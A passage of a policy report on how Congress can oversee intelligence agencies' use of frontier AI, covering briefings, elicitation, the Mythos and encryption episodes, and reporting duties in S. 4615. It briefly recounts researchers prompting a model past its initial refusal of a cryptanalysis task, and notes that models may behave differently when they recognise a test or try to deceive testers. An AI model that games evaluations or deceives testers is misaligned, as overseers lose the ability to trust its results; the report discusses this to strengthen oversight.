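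Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal agencies, have clearances and access to their agencies' records. They can check a briefing against the underlying documents, which is often what a committee most needs. Their investigation of the surveillance program that had worried Rockefeller shows that this work can be valuable but slow. Congress ordered it in July 2008, and the inspectors general of five agencies published an unclassified report a year later, six years after Rockefeller's letter.

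Inspectors general are not fully independent, since the President can remove them. To protect vital national security interests, the Director of National Intelligence can also stop a review by the intelligence community's inspector general, but must explain the decision to the intelligence committees within seven days. The current director leads the President's AI task force, so he could block an inquiry into his own work. Inspectors general employ mostly auditors, investigators and lawyers, and might need to borrow engineers from the agency under review.

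### Clearances for AI researchers

The Senate Intelligence Committee also argued in its August 2026 report that the country could counter foreign threats far better if top AI companies and scientists got their clearances faster or received one-time read-ins. Officials could use these to warn a developer about spies trying to steal its models, for example. The committee directed counterintelligence officials and the FBI to write a strategy for exchanging threat information with AI companies and researchers. It did not order anyone to issue clearances, and it did not propose that the researchers advise Congress.

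The same people could help Congress once they had clearances, if the committee's leaders agreed to share material with them. Senate committees can also hire consultants, but they may spend only a limited part of their funds on them. The U.S. Senate's *Committee Expenditure Authorizations* supplies sample contracts. A one-time read-in would suffice for a single question, such as whether a test was hard enough to support an official's conclusion.

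Security officials could reasonably object that quick approvals let unsuitable people in. The committee seems to share some of this worry, because the same report asks for annual figures on interim clearances and other exceptions to normal vetting. Some researchers may also refuse, because anyone who gains access to SCI must agree, for life, to submit related writing for government review before publication. That would be a heavy burden for an academic who publishes on AI safety every few months and needs access for only one briefing.

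### Running a model in a secure room

Committee staff might learn more from using a model than from any description of it. They could begin with public models, which require no clearance. If a public model can find a serious flaw in a common program, an agency with the same model and fewer safeguards can presumably do at least as much. But Senate offices don't have the most advanced tools, and the House's own AI policy focuses on administration and legislative drafting, according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rules Changes Affecting Committee Procedure in the 119th Congress (2025-2026)*.

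An unreleased model is harder to arrange. Installing its weights in a committee's secure rooms would require specialized servers, with more power and cooling than an ordinary office has. It would also make those rooms a prime target for foreign spies, and most developers would probably refuse. A secure terminal in the committee's rooms, connected to a copy that the agency or developer runs elsewhere, would be far more practical. For this the committee would need the following:

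- consent from the agency and the developer, whose confidentiality conditions may not allow for congressional users;
- equipment and a connection that the chamber's security office and the agency accept for classified work;
- a version of the model with the same safeguards and tools as the one the agency tested;
- two or three engineers with experience of testing models, whom AI companies would pay far more than Congress does;
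- an agreement about who can read the logs.

The logs could cause the most trouble, because an agency that could see every query would learn what the committee suspected and could prepare its answers. But the operator needs some record in case someone misuses a dangerous model. The committee and the operator could agree to keep the logs sealed unless there is a security incident.

Even good engineers could not repeat the NSA's whole benchmark from one terminal, because many cyber tests need simulated networks and a lot of computing power. They could repeat a few tests with different instructions and see whether the results changed. If the model succeeded, that would be strong evidence that it had an ability the agency had missed or left out of its briefing. Failure would be much weaker evidence that it lacked the ability, because a more skilled team with more time might have gotten it to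 succeed.

An easier option would be for the committee's staff to choose tasks and watch the agency's testers run them. Section 704 of the Senate committee's 2026 bill would direct the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center to offer companies and academics a research test-bed, including for testing models before deployment. An amendment could open the test-bed to congressional staff for this purpose. The NSA would still control the equipment, so the committee might ask the developer to run some of the same tasks on its own systems and compare the results.

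## Judging whether a briefing shows what a model can do

Most legislators will never run a classified AI model themselves. They will hear an official describe what it did in a test. An accurate description can still mislead them, because the result depends on how the testers ran the model as well as on the model itself. A model that fails to break into a simulated power company might succeed with better instructions, more computing power or a diagram of the network.

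### One model, two scores

A model's test score can depend heavily on its setup, the software that passes it each problem and can control what it remembers and which tools it has. ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, puts a model into unfamiliar, game-like environments and leaves it to work out the rules. In November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the test with the standard setup and 100% with a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize figures that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

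An official could truthfully give a committee either number. The standard setup is better for comparing models. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on it, so an official who compared that score with Astra's 100% would wrongly rank Astra first. The adapted setup is more useful for estimating danger, because a capable attacker would adapt the setup too. If a committee wants to know whether an agency's own system works, neither score helps much unless the agency uses a similar setup.

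Elicitation is the effort, tools and computing power that testers use to bring out a model's best performance. Results also depend on the version of the model, including whether it has its usual safeguards, and on the data it was given in training or testing. The task is easier for a model that has a target program's source code than for one that must probe the program from outside, and a model trained on a test's answers may only be reproducing them.

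### What sixty hours of effort found

Anthropic's work on encryption in the summer of 2026 shows what elicitation involves in practice. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how the company's researchers used Claude Mythos Preview to find a serious weakness in HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither result affected any system in use.

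Anthropic's Mythos model found an attack on the cryptographic algorithm HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms*. Human experts had reviewed HAWK for more than two years. Several AI agents worked on the problem together. One tried to dismiss the crucial idea as infeasible, but another worked out how to exploit it. The researcher in charge was not an expert in this branch of cryptography and mostly managed the project.

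His persistence may have mattered more than his expertise. The model at first refused the AES task. Willison (2026) quotes some of the researchers' prompts, including a complaint that models consider such a problem "impossible to solve so they don't try". Later prompts told the model to aim higher and to stop changing the target.

If a government tester had given the same model one attempt and an hour to attack HAWK, the tester would probably have reported honestly that the model found nothing. An official might then have wrongly told a committee that the model couldn't weaken HAWK.

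Agencies can't put this much effort into every task. A benchmark of 200 tasks at $100,000 each would cost $20 million for every model tested. But a committee can ask which tasks got serious effort and why the agency chose them. It should be most skeptical of officials' claims that a model can't do something dangerous when testers spent very little trying to make it do so.

### How far a report can fall behind

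Even a careful test describes a model at only one date. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, frontier models scored under 1% on it, according to the ARC Prize Foundation. About eight months later, Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup, an average gain of almost 9 points a month. At that pace, scores would rise by just over 50 points in 180 days, the period that the Senate Intelligence Committee's bill, S. 4615, uses for a report on AI.

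The delay could easily be longer, because agencies need time to write and clear a report. Suppose an agency finished testing on March 31 and filed its report 60 days later, on May 30. Its next report would be due 180 days after that, on November 26. For most of November, the latest report the committee had would have shown the best models scoring below 1%, although one had already scored 70.3%.

This is close to a worst case. ARC-AGI-3 was a new test on which models did extremely poorly, and scores on such tests can rise very quickly once developers make some progress. The ability to break into computer networks may improve more steadily. A model that scores under 1% also has room to gain 50 points, unlike one that already succeeds at most tasks. Still, a legislator reading a report on a model's abilities should look first for the date of the tests, which may be much earlier than the date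 on the cover.

### Senator Warner's statement about Mythos

On June 11, 2026, Senator Mark Warner, vice chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, argued that developers should have to submit advanced models for testing before release. He said General Joshua Rudd, who leads the NSA and US Cyber Command, had told him that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks, according to Straight Arrow's *No, the NSA wasn't hacked by AI. Here's what actually happened*.

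Few legislators are better placed than Warner to know. The Decoder's *The NSA is using Anthropic's most powerful AI model Mythos* recounted an Axios report, based on two sources, that the NSA was using Mythos Preview. But Warner was passing on Rudd's account in support of a policy Warner favored, and the public doesn't have Rudd's own words.

Mythos found the vulnerabilities in a controlled exercise, not by breaking into the NSA from outside. An unnamed US official told the Associated Press that it had found them within hours but had not necessarily exploited them, according to TechRadar's *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software*. Finding a flaw is very different from exploiting it, because the flaw may be out of any attacker's reach, or a second defense may stop anyone who uses it. The official might have had a reason to play the result down, since it reflects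 badly on the people who protect those systems, but this narrower account fits the other evidence better.

That evidence makes it easy to believe that Mythos found flaws quickly. TechRadar reported Anthropic's statement that about 50 companies using the model had discovered more than 10,000 critical or high-severity vulnerabilities in roughly two months. Cloudflare, which runs part of the internet's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. If classified systems are similar, "vulnerabilities" found in almost all of them could be mostly minor.

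The NSA has not said what it found, and published accounts differ on basic points. TechRadar described a joint exercise by Anthropic's team and the agency, while Straight Arrow wrote that the NSA itself reportedly used the model to probe its own networks. TechRadar identified the model as Mythos Preview, but a newer version, Mythos 5, also existed by then, and "Mythos" could refer to either.

The remark lost its context as it spread. The Economist quoted it in an article about the government's restrictions on Anthropic. Shashank Joshi, who wrote the article, later said on X that readers shouldn't take the remark literally, because the result surely depended on using Mythos "alongside other tools under very particular conditions". He said it had been a mistake to leave out such caveats. By then social media users had turned the quotation into "NSA confirms a breach", according to Straight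 Arrow.

On June 22, Paganini (2026) published the claim under the headline *Anthropic's Mythos AI broke into almost all NSA classified systems in hours*, although his article called it unverified. He also wrote that Warner meant systems run by the NSA and Cyber Command, but Warner had said only "our" systems, which could mean those two agencies' networks or the whole government's.

A colleague who heard Warner's statement would have needed to ask at least the following:

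- Which systems did the testers include, and how many of them make up "almost all"?
- Did the model start outside the networks, or did it have an employee's login or the systems' source code?
- Did it find flaws, carry out working attacks or reach classified data?
- What did people and other software contribute?
- Does "weeks" refer to a team of human experts or to an older model?
- Which version of Mythos was it, and were its usual safeguards in place?
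- Has anyone repaired the flaws?

Rudd could probably have answered most of these in a secure room without describing any flaws. Warner may well know the answers. But the public version of his claim supports only the conclusion that testers using Mythos found weaknesses in most of the classified systems they examined, much faster than they expected or were used to. That would still be a good reason to test such models before release, as Warner argued.

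### The encryption weaknesses

Warner's statement at least identified a model and an alleged result. In the autumn of 2026, officials and companies disclosed that AI had found weaknesses in widely used encryption, but not which encryption or how serious the weaknesses were. The events happened in this order, although the private warnings became public only on December 6:

- From the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption, VandeHei reported. The administration asked them to pause the work.
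- On November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on mathematics behind two post-quantum standards, which are meant to withstand future quantum computers. Independent cryptographers said it would need far more computing power than existing attacks that are already impractical, according to Sabin (2026), in *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings*. The companies later said the secret findings were unrelated.
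- On December 2, the NSA (2026) told operators of the government's most sensitive systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use. Eight companies endorsed the government's guidance in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).
- On December 5, Anthropic (2026) published a statement with OpenAI confirming that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had "promptly reported" these to the government.
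- On December 6, Reuters reported that the NSA had already shut down the companies' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, according to Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

No public account shows that anyone told a congressional committee about the findings before December 2, or gives the date a committee first heard. This is weak evidence that nobody did, because a classified briefing would normally leave no public trace. OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed a House committee's staff in April, but that was before the private warnings VandeHei described. The companies said they wouldn't publish exact discovery timelines, so outsiders can't work out how long the government kept the findings to itself.

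According to Soghoian, Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, wrote on X that his company had been briefed and that the matter was serious. It is reasonable to brief a company that must replace its encryption before briefing a legislator, who can't do that work. But if a committee that oversees the NSA heard later than Cloudflare, this doesn't explain why.

A committee could settle the matter by asking the NSA when it received the first warning and when it first told a member of Congress. Neither date would help an attacker find the weaknesses. The committee could also ask whether the NSA already knew about the weaknesses before the warning. Soghoian considers this the underlying question, since the companies said the flaws had always existed, and the NSA both breaks foreign encryption and protects American systems. An agency that had used a flaw for years would have a strong interest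 in how others described it.

### Two official descriptions on one day

The NSA's public statements on December 2 gave quite different impressions of the threat. In its notice to operators, the agency said the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computers, presented "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In a joint statement with CISA and the White House cyber office, it said recent AI advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to the encryption concerned.

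Both statements can be true. Adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read once they can, so a method that becomes practical in five years could expose secrets sent today. That is a serious problem for an intelligence agency, even if nobody's bank account is at risk now. But a legislator who heard only one of the statements could be alarmed or reassured, depending on which one it was. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reported that the mixed messages left even cybersecurity experts unsure how severe the threat was.

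Soghoian collected the conclusions of the experts who tried to fill the gaps. Prince advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the main methods securing web traffic, were affected. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a respected encryption library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack on common elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him one such curve was "broken", but he noted that cryptographers use the word differently from most people. They can call a method broken if an attack needs less work than the method's designers promised, even if that is still far more work than any real computer could do. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the notices.

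Computing power may explain much of the confusion. VandeHei reported that the companies had not cracked encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. The answer to "Can AI break encryption?" could then be "no" for the budget the companies had spent and "perhaps" for a larger one. An official who gave only the first answer would leave out what a committee most needed to know. A useful answer would estimate how much breaking encryption would cost and how fast that cost is falling.

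The government had a strong reason not to name the weak methods, because doing so would have told every attacker where to look. But the secrecy may have been less effective than officials hoped. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use, according to *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026). If Valsorda's inference from that guidance was right, a foreign intelligence service could have made it too. Only people with less expertise, including most of Congress, would then have been left guessing.

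Stopping the research would also make the threat harder to judge. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) described an instruction to stop, whereas VandeHei described a request and said it was unclear whether every company complied. If they did stop, the government may know only what models could do to encryption at the time of the last experiment, while the models keep improving. The companies' statement of December 5 argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from finding the same weaknesses. A committee should therefore ask whether the research continues anywhere, including inside the NSA, before it relies on any assessment of the danger.

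### Deeks's double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, argues in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that AI creates a new obstacle to overseeing national security agencies. Secrecy already hides much of their work from Congress, the courts and the public. With many AI systems, even the developers can't fully explain why a model produced a particular output. When an agency uses such a system for secret work, outsiders can't see what it does, and the few people who can may not understand it. This weakens the usual checks on officials, which depend on someone being able to give reasons for a decision.

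Suppose a model picks out one person from millions for surveillance, and a legislator asks why. An official who is hiding nothing may still be able to say only that the model gave that person a high score.

One could reply that people are opaque too. An experienced analyst may not be able to say exactly why a message seemed suspicious, and the reasons she gives may not be the real ones. A model is easier to test than she is, because testers can give it the same case a thousand times, change a single fact and see whether the answer changes. They can measure how often it is wrong without knowing how it works. On this view, secrecy is the main obstacle, and the opacity of models adds little to it.

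The reply is persuasive for questions about capability. Without understanding how a neural network works internally, someone at the NSA or the companies could have supplied almost everything missing from the accounts of Mythos and the encryption findings, such as which systems the testers used or what an attack would cost.

Deeks's argument is stronger when the question is how an agency uses a model. The law may forbid choosing a surveillance target for a particular reason, such as the person's religion, and error rates alone won't show whether the model did so. Changing one fact at a time in the test cases helps, but testers could easily miss the influence of religion because a model can infer it from a name, an address or a pattern of travel. Repeated testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in use as in tests, which may not be true if it can recognize a test.

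### A checklist for briefings

A legislator can use the questions below without technical training, and an agency that has tested a model properly should have the answers.

| Question | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Which version did you test, and when? | The official gives a product name without a date, or developers have since released better models. |
| How hard did you try? | The committee gets one score, with nothing about the setup, the number of attempts or the cost. |
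| What did the model have to start with? | Nobody in the room can say whether it had source code, passwords or human help. |
| What counted as success? | "Found a flaw" becomes "broke in" as the briefing goes on. |
| Out of how many attempts or targets? | The official says "almost all" or "rarely" and has no total. |
| What could people or older models do? | The official says "in hours" but doesn't know how long experts would take. |
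| What did you leave out? | The official reports "no evidence" of a danger that nobody tested for. |
| Who else can check the result? | Only the team that ran the test has seen the records. |

Some results are easier to check than others. The cryptography post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can check a complete attack like the one on HAWK by running the code to see whether it recovers secret keys from a weaker version of the scheme. A claim that a model has made an attack somewhat faster, as with AES, is much harder to confirm. A computer can check a formal proof of the claim, but experts still have to check that it proves the statement that matters. For such a result, a committee would want the opinion of an expert who didn't work on the test.

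An official will sometimes have a good reason to withhold an answer, particularly about what the model started with, because the answer could reveal how the agency gets into foreign networks. The committee should then find out whether the official knows the answer and can't share it, or doesn't know. If the agency doesn't know, clearing more people for the briefing won't help, and the committee should ask for another test.

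## Writing a reporting duty for executive use of AI

A committee that relies on briefings has to know enough to ask for them. A statute can instead require an agency to write down certain facts by a fixed date, whether or not anyone asks. Section 705 of S. 4615, the Senate's intelligence authorization bill for 2027, would create such a duty for the intelligence agencies' new uses of AI. It would improve on the present law, but an agency could avoid it fairly easily.

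### Duties already in force

The closest existing equivalent to such a duty is the intelligence agencies' use-case inventories, which list what the agencies use AI for. The agencies keep them under guidance based on a section of the 2023 intelligence authorization act, 50 U.S.C. 3334m. That statute remained in force when President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its separate inventory of high-impact uses. But the inventories record purposes, so an entry such as "translation" may not show which model is used or how well it performs. A committee can ask for the underlying records, which the agencies have a general duty to provide.

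Civilian agencies publish inventories of their AI uses. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, required agencies to list those uses every year, and Congress put a similar duty into law in 2022. The order exempts defense and national security systems. Federal law defines national security systems broadly, to include those used for intelligence, code-breaking, weapons and the command of military forces. A voter can look up how the Department of Agriculture uses AI, but not how the NSA does. The exemption makes sense for public lists, because a list of the NSA's uses could help foreign governments work out what it collects. But that doesn't justify keeping the list from a congressional committee that can read it in a secure room.

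The 2025 defense authorization act requires the Secretary of Defense to report to the defense committees every year through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems. The Pentagon uses the term for weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A model that ranks a thousand possible targets for an officer to approve is not such a weapon, even if the officer spends ten seconds on each. A complete report could therefore omit the way frontier models are most likely to influence who is killed.

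The newest law in force is the intelligence authorization for 2026, which U.S. Congress (2025) enacted as division F of Public Law 119-60, the yearly defense act. Its section 6604 requires agencies to remove certain applications from national security systems. The Senate Intelligence Committee now wants to extend the rule to products from a much longer list of Chinese companies. Such a ban controls which software the agencies run, but a committee still needs another way to learn how the agencies use the models they keep.

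### What section 705 would require

Under section 705, the Director of National Intelligence would send the intelligence committees one consolidated report on every "novel use" of AI that any intelligence agency is considering for the following year. According to the text of the U.S. Senate's bill, a use is novel if it meets any of these tests:

- It is a capability, or a combination of capabilities, that has not previously appeared in an intelligence agency's use-case inventory.
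- It would break a restriction in the inventory.
- It counts as high-impact under the executive branch's policies.

The first report would be due 90 days after the bill became law, and another would follow every 180 days until the duty expired on October 1, 2032. If the President signed the bill on December 18, 2026, exactly a year after he signed the last one, the committees would get reports on March 18 and September 14, 2027, and about ten more after that. Each report would cover the year ahead, so a use that an agency planned well in advance should appear in two reports before it began.

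The word "considering" strengthens the duty, because an agency would have to report a use before it had approved the plan, found the money or signed a contract. Unlike section 705, the general duty to keep the committees informed applies in advance only to "significant" activities, and the agency decides which activities are significant.

Each report must describe seven things:

- the hardware and software the use needs;
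- what the agency would do with the technology;
- its risks and advantages;
- measures to reduce the risks;
- the tests the agency has done;
- the tests it still needs, and whether it has the resources for them;
- any expected increase in cost.

The item on missing tests may be the most valuable, because officials seldom volunteer what they have not tested and a committee without engineers might not think to ask. A written admission also gives the committee something specific to follow up on.

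### An NSA deployment under section 705

Suppose that in January 2027 the NSA decides to let an AI agent manage the foreign internet routers that the NSA has secretly broken into. The agent would choose which messages to copy, and would break into another router whenever an owner repaired one. In this scenario, NSA staff still do this work, and the agency hopes to hand it over to the agent that November.

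The report of March 18 should include the plan, since the NSA is considering it and would start within a year. The capability is new if the agency's inventory mentions finding software flaws but not running operations. The report might say that the agent needs 300 servers and a commercial frontier model with reduced safeguards, and that it could watch three times as many routers as the staff can. The agent might enter a hospital's router by mistake, so an employee would approve each move into a new country. Testers have run it for two weeks on a simulated network. They still need to try it on unfamiliar equipment but lack the engineers to do so. The work would cost $40 million more a year.

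A committee that read this in March could insist on the missing test before November and use the September report to check whether the NSA had done it.

But the NSA could satisfy the seven requirements without revealing some of the most important facts. Section 705 doesn't expressly require the model's name or version, and the developer might well replace the model between March and November. The NSA must describe "test and evaluation activities", but not their results, so it could report a two-week test without disclosing that the agent entered the wrong network forty times. It also need not give the legal basis for the use or identify who is responsible if something goes wrong. Once the agent started work, the NSA would no longer be "considering" it, and so would not have to include its performance in any later report.

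With slightly different timing, the agent might never appear in a report. If the NSA added it to the inventory on March 1, the agency could argue on March 18 that the inventory had "previously" included the capability. If the agency conceived the plan on March 25 and began on August 1, the whole process would fall between two reports. The Senate Intelligence Committee's explanation says the reports should come before deployment, but section 705 does not bar an agency from deploying first.

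The definition is also ambiguous because it refers to the inventory of "an" intelligence agency, not specifically the one planning the use. If the CIA had already listed a similar agent, the NSA might claim that the capability was no longer novel. A drafter could prevent most of these evasions by measuring novelty against the last inventory the same agency sent to the committees and by requiring notice before any novel use begins.

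### Uses and users that section 705 would miss

An agency with no inventory would have to report every AI use it planned, because none would have been listed before, while one with a long, vague inventory might have to report almost nothing. An entry such as "support to cyber operations" could cover both a model that suggests a line of code and an agent that runs an entire attack. Replacing a model with a far better one under the same entry might not count as novel either, although models have improved very quickly. The committees might hear about a dozen minor new uses but not about a major upgrade to an existing one.

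The high-impact test should catch some of these cases, but the executive branch controls what "high-impact" means. The framework that defined the term for national security agencies disappeared along with NSM-25. White House guidance for civilian agencies still applies the term to AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety, but an intelligence agency could argue that this guidance doesn't cover it. Congress could settle the matter by defining the term in the statute, because a later memorandum couldn't rescind that definition.

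Section 705 applies only to the intelligence community, which does not include US Cyber Command. If Cyber Command ran the router agent for a military operation, the defense committees would depend on the notices of cyber operations that the law already requires. Section 705 would also not cover most uses of the Pentagon's new classified AI networks.

The White House is harder to include. A President could object that Congress has no right to a report on the advice his staff receive, whether it comes from a person or a model. Congress might avoid some of that dispute by placing the duty on whichever agency or contractor supplies the model. The supplier would report that it had given White House staff access to a frontier model, how many of them used it, and any safeguards it had removed, but not what the staff asked. A committee could use the report to decide where to look for misuse, though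 the report would not reveal misuse directly.

Section 705 has no exception for compartments. It also lacks the phrase "to the extent consistent with the protection of intelligence sources and methods", which the same bill includes in its section on reports about intelligence sharing with Israel. A committee could cite that contrast to argue that section 705 allows no omissions. But the officials who compile the report might not know about uses in compartments they can't access. The bill could require each agency to report such uses separately to members with the right access, and to tell the full committees how many there were so that they would know to ask about them.

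Nobody outside the chain of command has to check the report. The agencies describe their own plans, and the Director of National Intelligence combines them. Each year, an inspector general could pick ten AI systems in use and check whether each had appeared in a report before its use began. This would take little effort and catch omissions better than rereading the report, because readers can't tell from the report alone what its authors left out.

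### Targeting, incidents and software flaws

Other sections of the same bill would require some of what section 705 leaves out. Section 702 covers intelligence that helps the United States choose targets for lethal attacks. The Director of National Intelligence would have 60 days to review the policies on using AI for this purpose, 90 days to review the actual workflows and 180 days to report to the intelligence committees. The National Intelligence Council, which writes the agencies' joint assessments, would study how errors or bias in frontier models could make targeting less accurate.

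The report under section 702 must identify the AI tools, the tasks they perform, how much autonomy they have, and whether a person must review their output before it goes out. It must also explain whether users learn about each tool's limits, such as the date its training data ends. A model trained on old records could identify a building as a barracks after it had become a school. The section requires an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed, so the public might learn something about the general rules.

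But section 702 requires only one report. It covers the intelligence agencies' contribution to targeting, not the military's own use of AI to choose or attack targets, though the agencies must also explain how they and the military divide the work. Section 706 would add a more lasting safeguard by requiring labels on AI output used in lethal targeting. Each label would identify the system or model, the task it performed and a contact for questions. Investigators examining a mistaken strike could then trace which model had contributed to it, provided that the labels stayed attached as the intelligence passed from one agency to another.

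Section 710 comes closest to requiring a report on what models can do. The NSA would have to brief the intelligence committees within 90 days on how many flaws AI has found in information systems. The briefing would also cover how any change in that number affects the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, in which several agencies decide whether to tell a vendor about a flaw or keep it secret for the government's use. The NSA would have to say whether outside attackers using AI now find flaws so quickly that the balance between secrecy and disclosure has changed. If criminals are likely to find a flaw within a week, keeping it secret gives the government much less advantage and leaves the public exposed.

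A separate report under section 710 would cover weaknesses in AI systems themselves, such as ways to steal a model or get around its safeguards. The NSA must assess whether putting these weaknesses through the existing review process would overwhelm vendors with notices. If that process can't handle them and they deserve review, the agency has 30 days to set up a way to include them.

Like the targeting report, the briefing on flaws would happen only once. It might give a committee a useful baseline, such as 3,000 flaws in six months, but a single figure can't show a trend. The bill could require the figure every quarter, broken down by severity and by whether the government decided to disclose each flaw or keep it secret. The bill's wording, vulnerabilities "of information systems", also may not cover mathematical weaknesses in encryption like those that AI companies disclosed in December.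 Adding "and cryptographic methods" would make clear that these are included.

Section 703 would have the intelligence agencies track incidents that compromise the security of their AI systems and review whether their tests keep up with the models' abilities. The incident records and review results would be very useful to Congress, but the section doesn't require the agencies to send them. It also gives much of this work to the intelligence community's chief AI officer. According to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026), that position has no basis in statute, and it is unclear whether anyone holds it now.

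### The bill's status and the House version

The Senate Intelligence Committee approved S. 4615 by 14 votes to 3 on May 20, 2026. The dissenters objected mainly to how the bill handled other classified activities. Several of its AI transparency provisions came from Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, according to the Gila Herald's *Kelly Secures AI Oversight Provisions in Annual Intelligence Bill*. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar, and the committee published its written explanation on August 5. The bill still appeared to be pending in early December.

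The House has its own version, H.R. 9624, introduced on July 9. The House Intelligence Committee (2026) announced on July 20 that it had approved the bill, which would create a chief AI officer for the intelligence community, expand the role of the NSA's AI Security Center and "significantly" increase funding for frontier models. The announcement mentions stronger requirements for sharing information about AI threats and safety, but no report on novel uses like the one in section 705. Federal News Network noted that the public text gives no further details of the funding.

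The House bill's budget provisions could still help a committee find AI projects. The bill says that a "significant" amount of intelligence funding doesn't appear in the budget documents agencies send to the committees, and it would require agencies to provide the full and accurate cost of each program, project and activity. Because servers for frontier models are expensive, complete accounts could reveal a project that nobody had reported as novel, though they would reveal much less about a model that a developer lent for free.

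The two bills can pass together. Last year's intelligence bill became law as part of the defense authorization, after the two intelligence committees negotiated a common text, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Explanatory Statement on the Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026*. The armed services leaders released their agreement on the defense bill on December 8, 2025. The House passed it 312 to 112 on December 10, the Senate passed it 77 to 20 on December 17, and the President signed it on December 18 (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

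The defense authorization for 2027 could carry the intelligence bill in the same way. The Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) identifies the two versions as H.R. 8800 and S. 4784. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA Resources* lists House floor action but no compromise text, which is only weak evidence that none exists. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in early January, both will lapse and the next Congress will have to introduce new bills.

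A large advantage of using the defense bill is that the same law could give the intelligence committees a report on the intelligence agencies and the defense committees a matching report on the rest of the military. But most members would have very little time to notice if negotiators had weakened or dropped section 705. House provisions on the use of public information in intelligence disappeared from last year's final bill in this way. A member who cares about section 705 would do better to talk to the negotiators before they publish a text than to wait for the vote.

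### Choices for a drafter

Anyone writing or amending a reporting duty has to make at least seven decisions. Most of the lighter options in this table come from section 705.

| Decision | Lighter option and the case for it | Stronger option and the case for it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | New uses only. Agencies already list their uses, so this is cheap. | New uses, major model upgrades and dangerous test results. Committees hear about a capability before operations depend on it. |
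| Content | A description of the plan. Agencies can write it before testing ends. | Also the model's version, test results, legal basis and human review. Staff can check the agency's conclusions. |
| Recipients | The intelligence committees. Fewer people learn the secret. | Also the defense committees for military uses. No use escapes because of who runs it. |
| Timing | Every 180 days. Regular dates are easy to plan for. | Also 30 days before a use begins, and 7 days after a serious incident. Nothing falls between reports. |
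| Form | Fully classified. Officials needn't decide what is safe to publish. | An unclassified summary, a classified annex and a separate channel for compartments. Other members and the public learn the basic numbers. |
| Verification | The Director's word. It needs no extra staff. | A yearly sample by an inspector general. Agencies can't count on an omission going unnoticed. |
| Penalty | None. Paperwork never stops an operation. | No money for an unreported use, with an exception for emergencies. Agencies have a reason to report on time. |

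The stronger timing has precedents elsewhere in S. 4615. Under section 709, the committees would get an assessment of the risks at least 90 days before the Commerce Department licensed an export of American model weights or advanced AI chips. Section 711 would bar from intelligence systems any model that has produced child sexual abuse material, unless it has adequate safeguards. An agency that waived the ban would have seven days to tell the committees why. Compared with 90 days' notice of an export license, 30 days' notice of a new surveillance system doesn't seem excessive.

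The trigger deserves the most care, since the best list of contents is useless if an agency never has to write the report. "Novel" and "significant" both invite argument. It would be better to use an event that leaves a record, such as the NSA director's decision under Executive Order 14409 that a model is a covered frontier model. An amendment might read:

> Not later than 14 days after determining that an artificial intelligence model is a covered frontier model, the Director of the National Security Agency shall submit to the congressional intelligence committees the results of the tests supporting that determination, whether or not any agency intends to use the model.

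The last clause would cover a capability that no agency had yet used, which present laws mostly do not. But the label covers only cyber abilities, and a President could abolish it by revoking the order, so the statute should include its own definition and might add biological weapons and attempts to deceive testers. Developers also submit models voluntarily, and some might stop if the test results went to Congress. The drafter could reassure them by copying section 701, which exempts what companies share under a new NSA program from public disclosure and preserves their trade secrets.

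A funding penalty needs similar care. It would have precedent, since Congress already forbids spending on a controlled access program before it has received notice. But if an agency failed to report a model that was defending hospital networks, an immediate cutoff would harm the hospitals. A 30-day grace period would give the agency time to correct an honest mistake. Alternatively, Congress could withhold part of the Director of National Intelligence's administrative budget until an overdue report arrived, which would inconvenience the officials responsible without interrupting operations.

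### The joint committee on atomic energy

Congress once wrote a much broader duty for a dangerous new technology. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a joint committee of nine senators and nine representatives. It required the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that ran the nuclear program, to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" of its activities. The later intelligence laws use the same words. A 1954 revision extended the duty to the Defense Department for all its work on developing or using atomic energy, and required every other agency to give the committee any information it requested on the subject.

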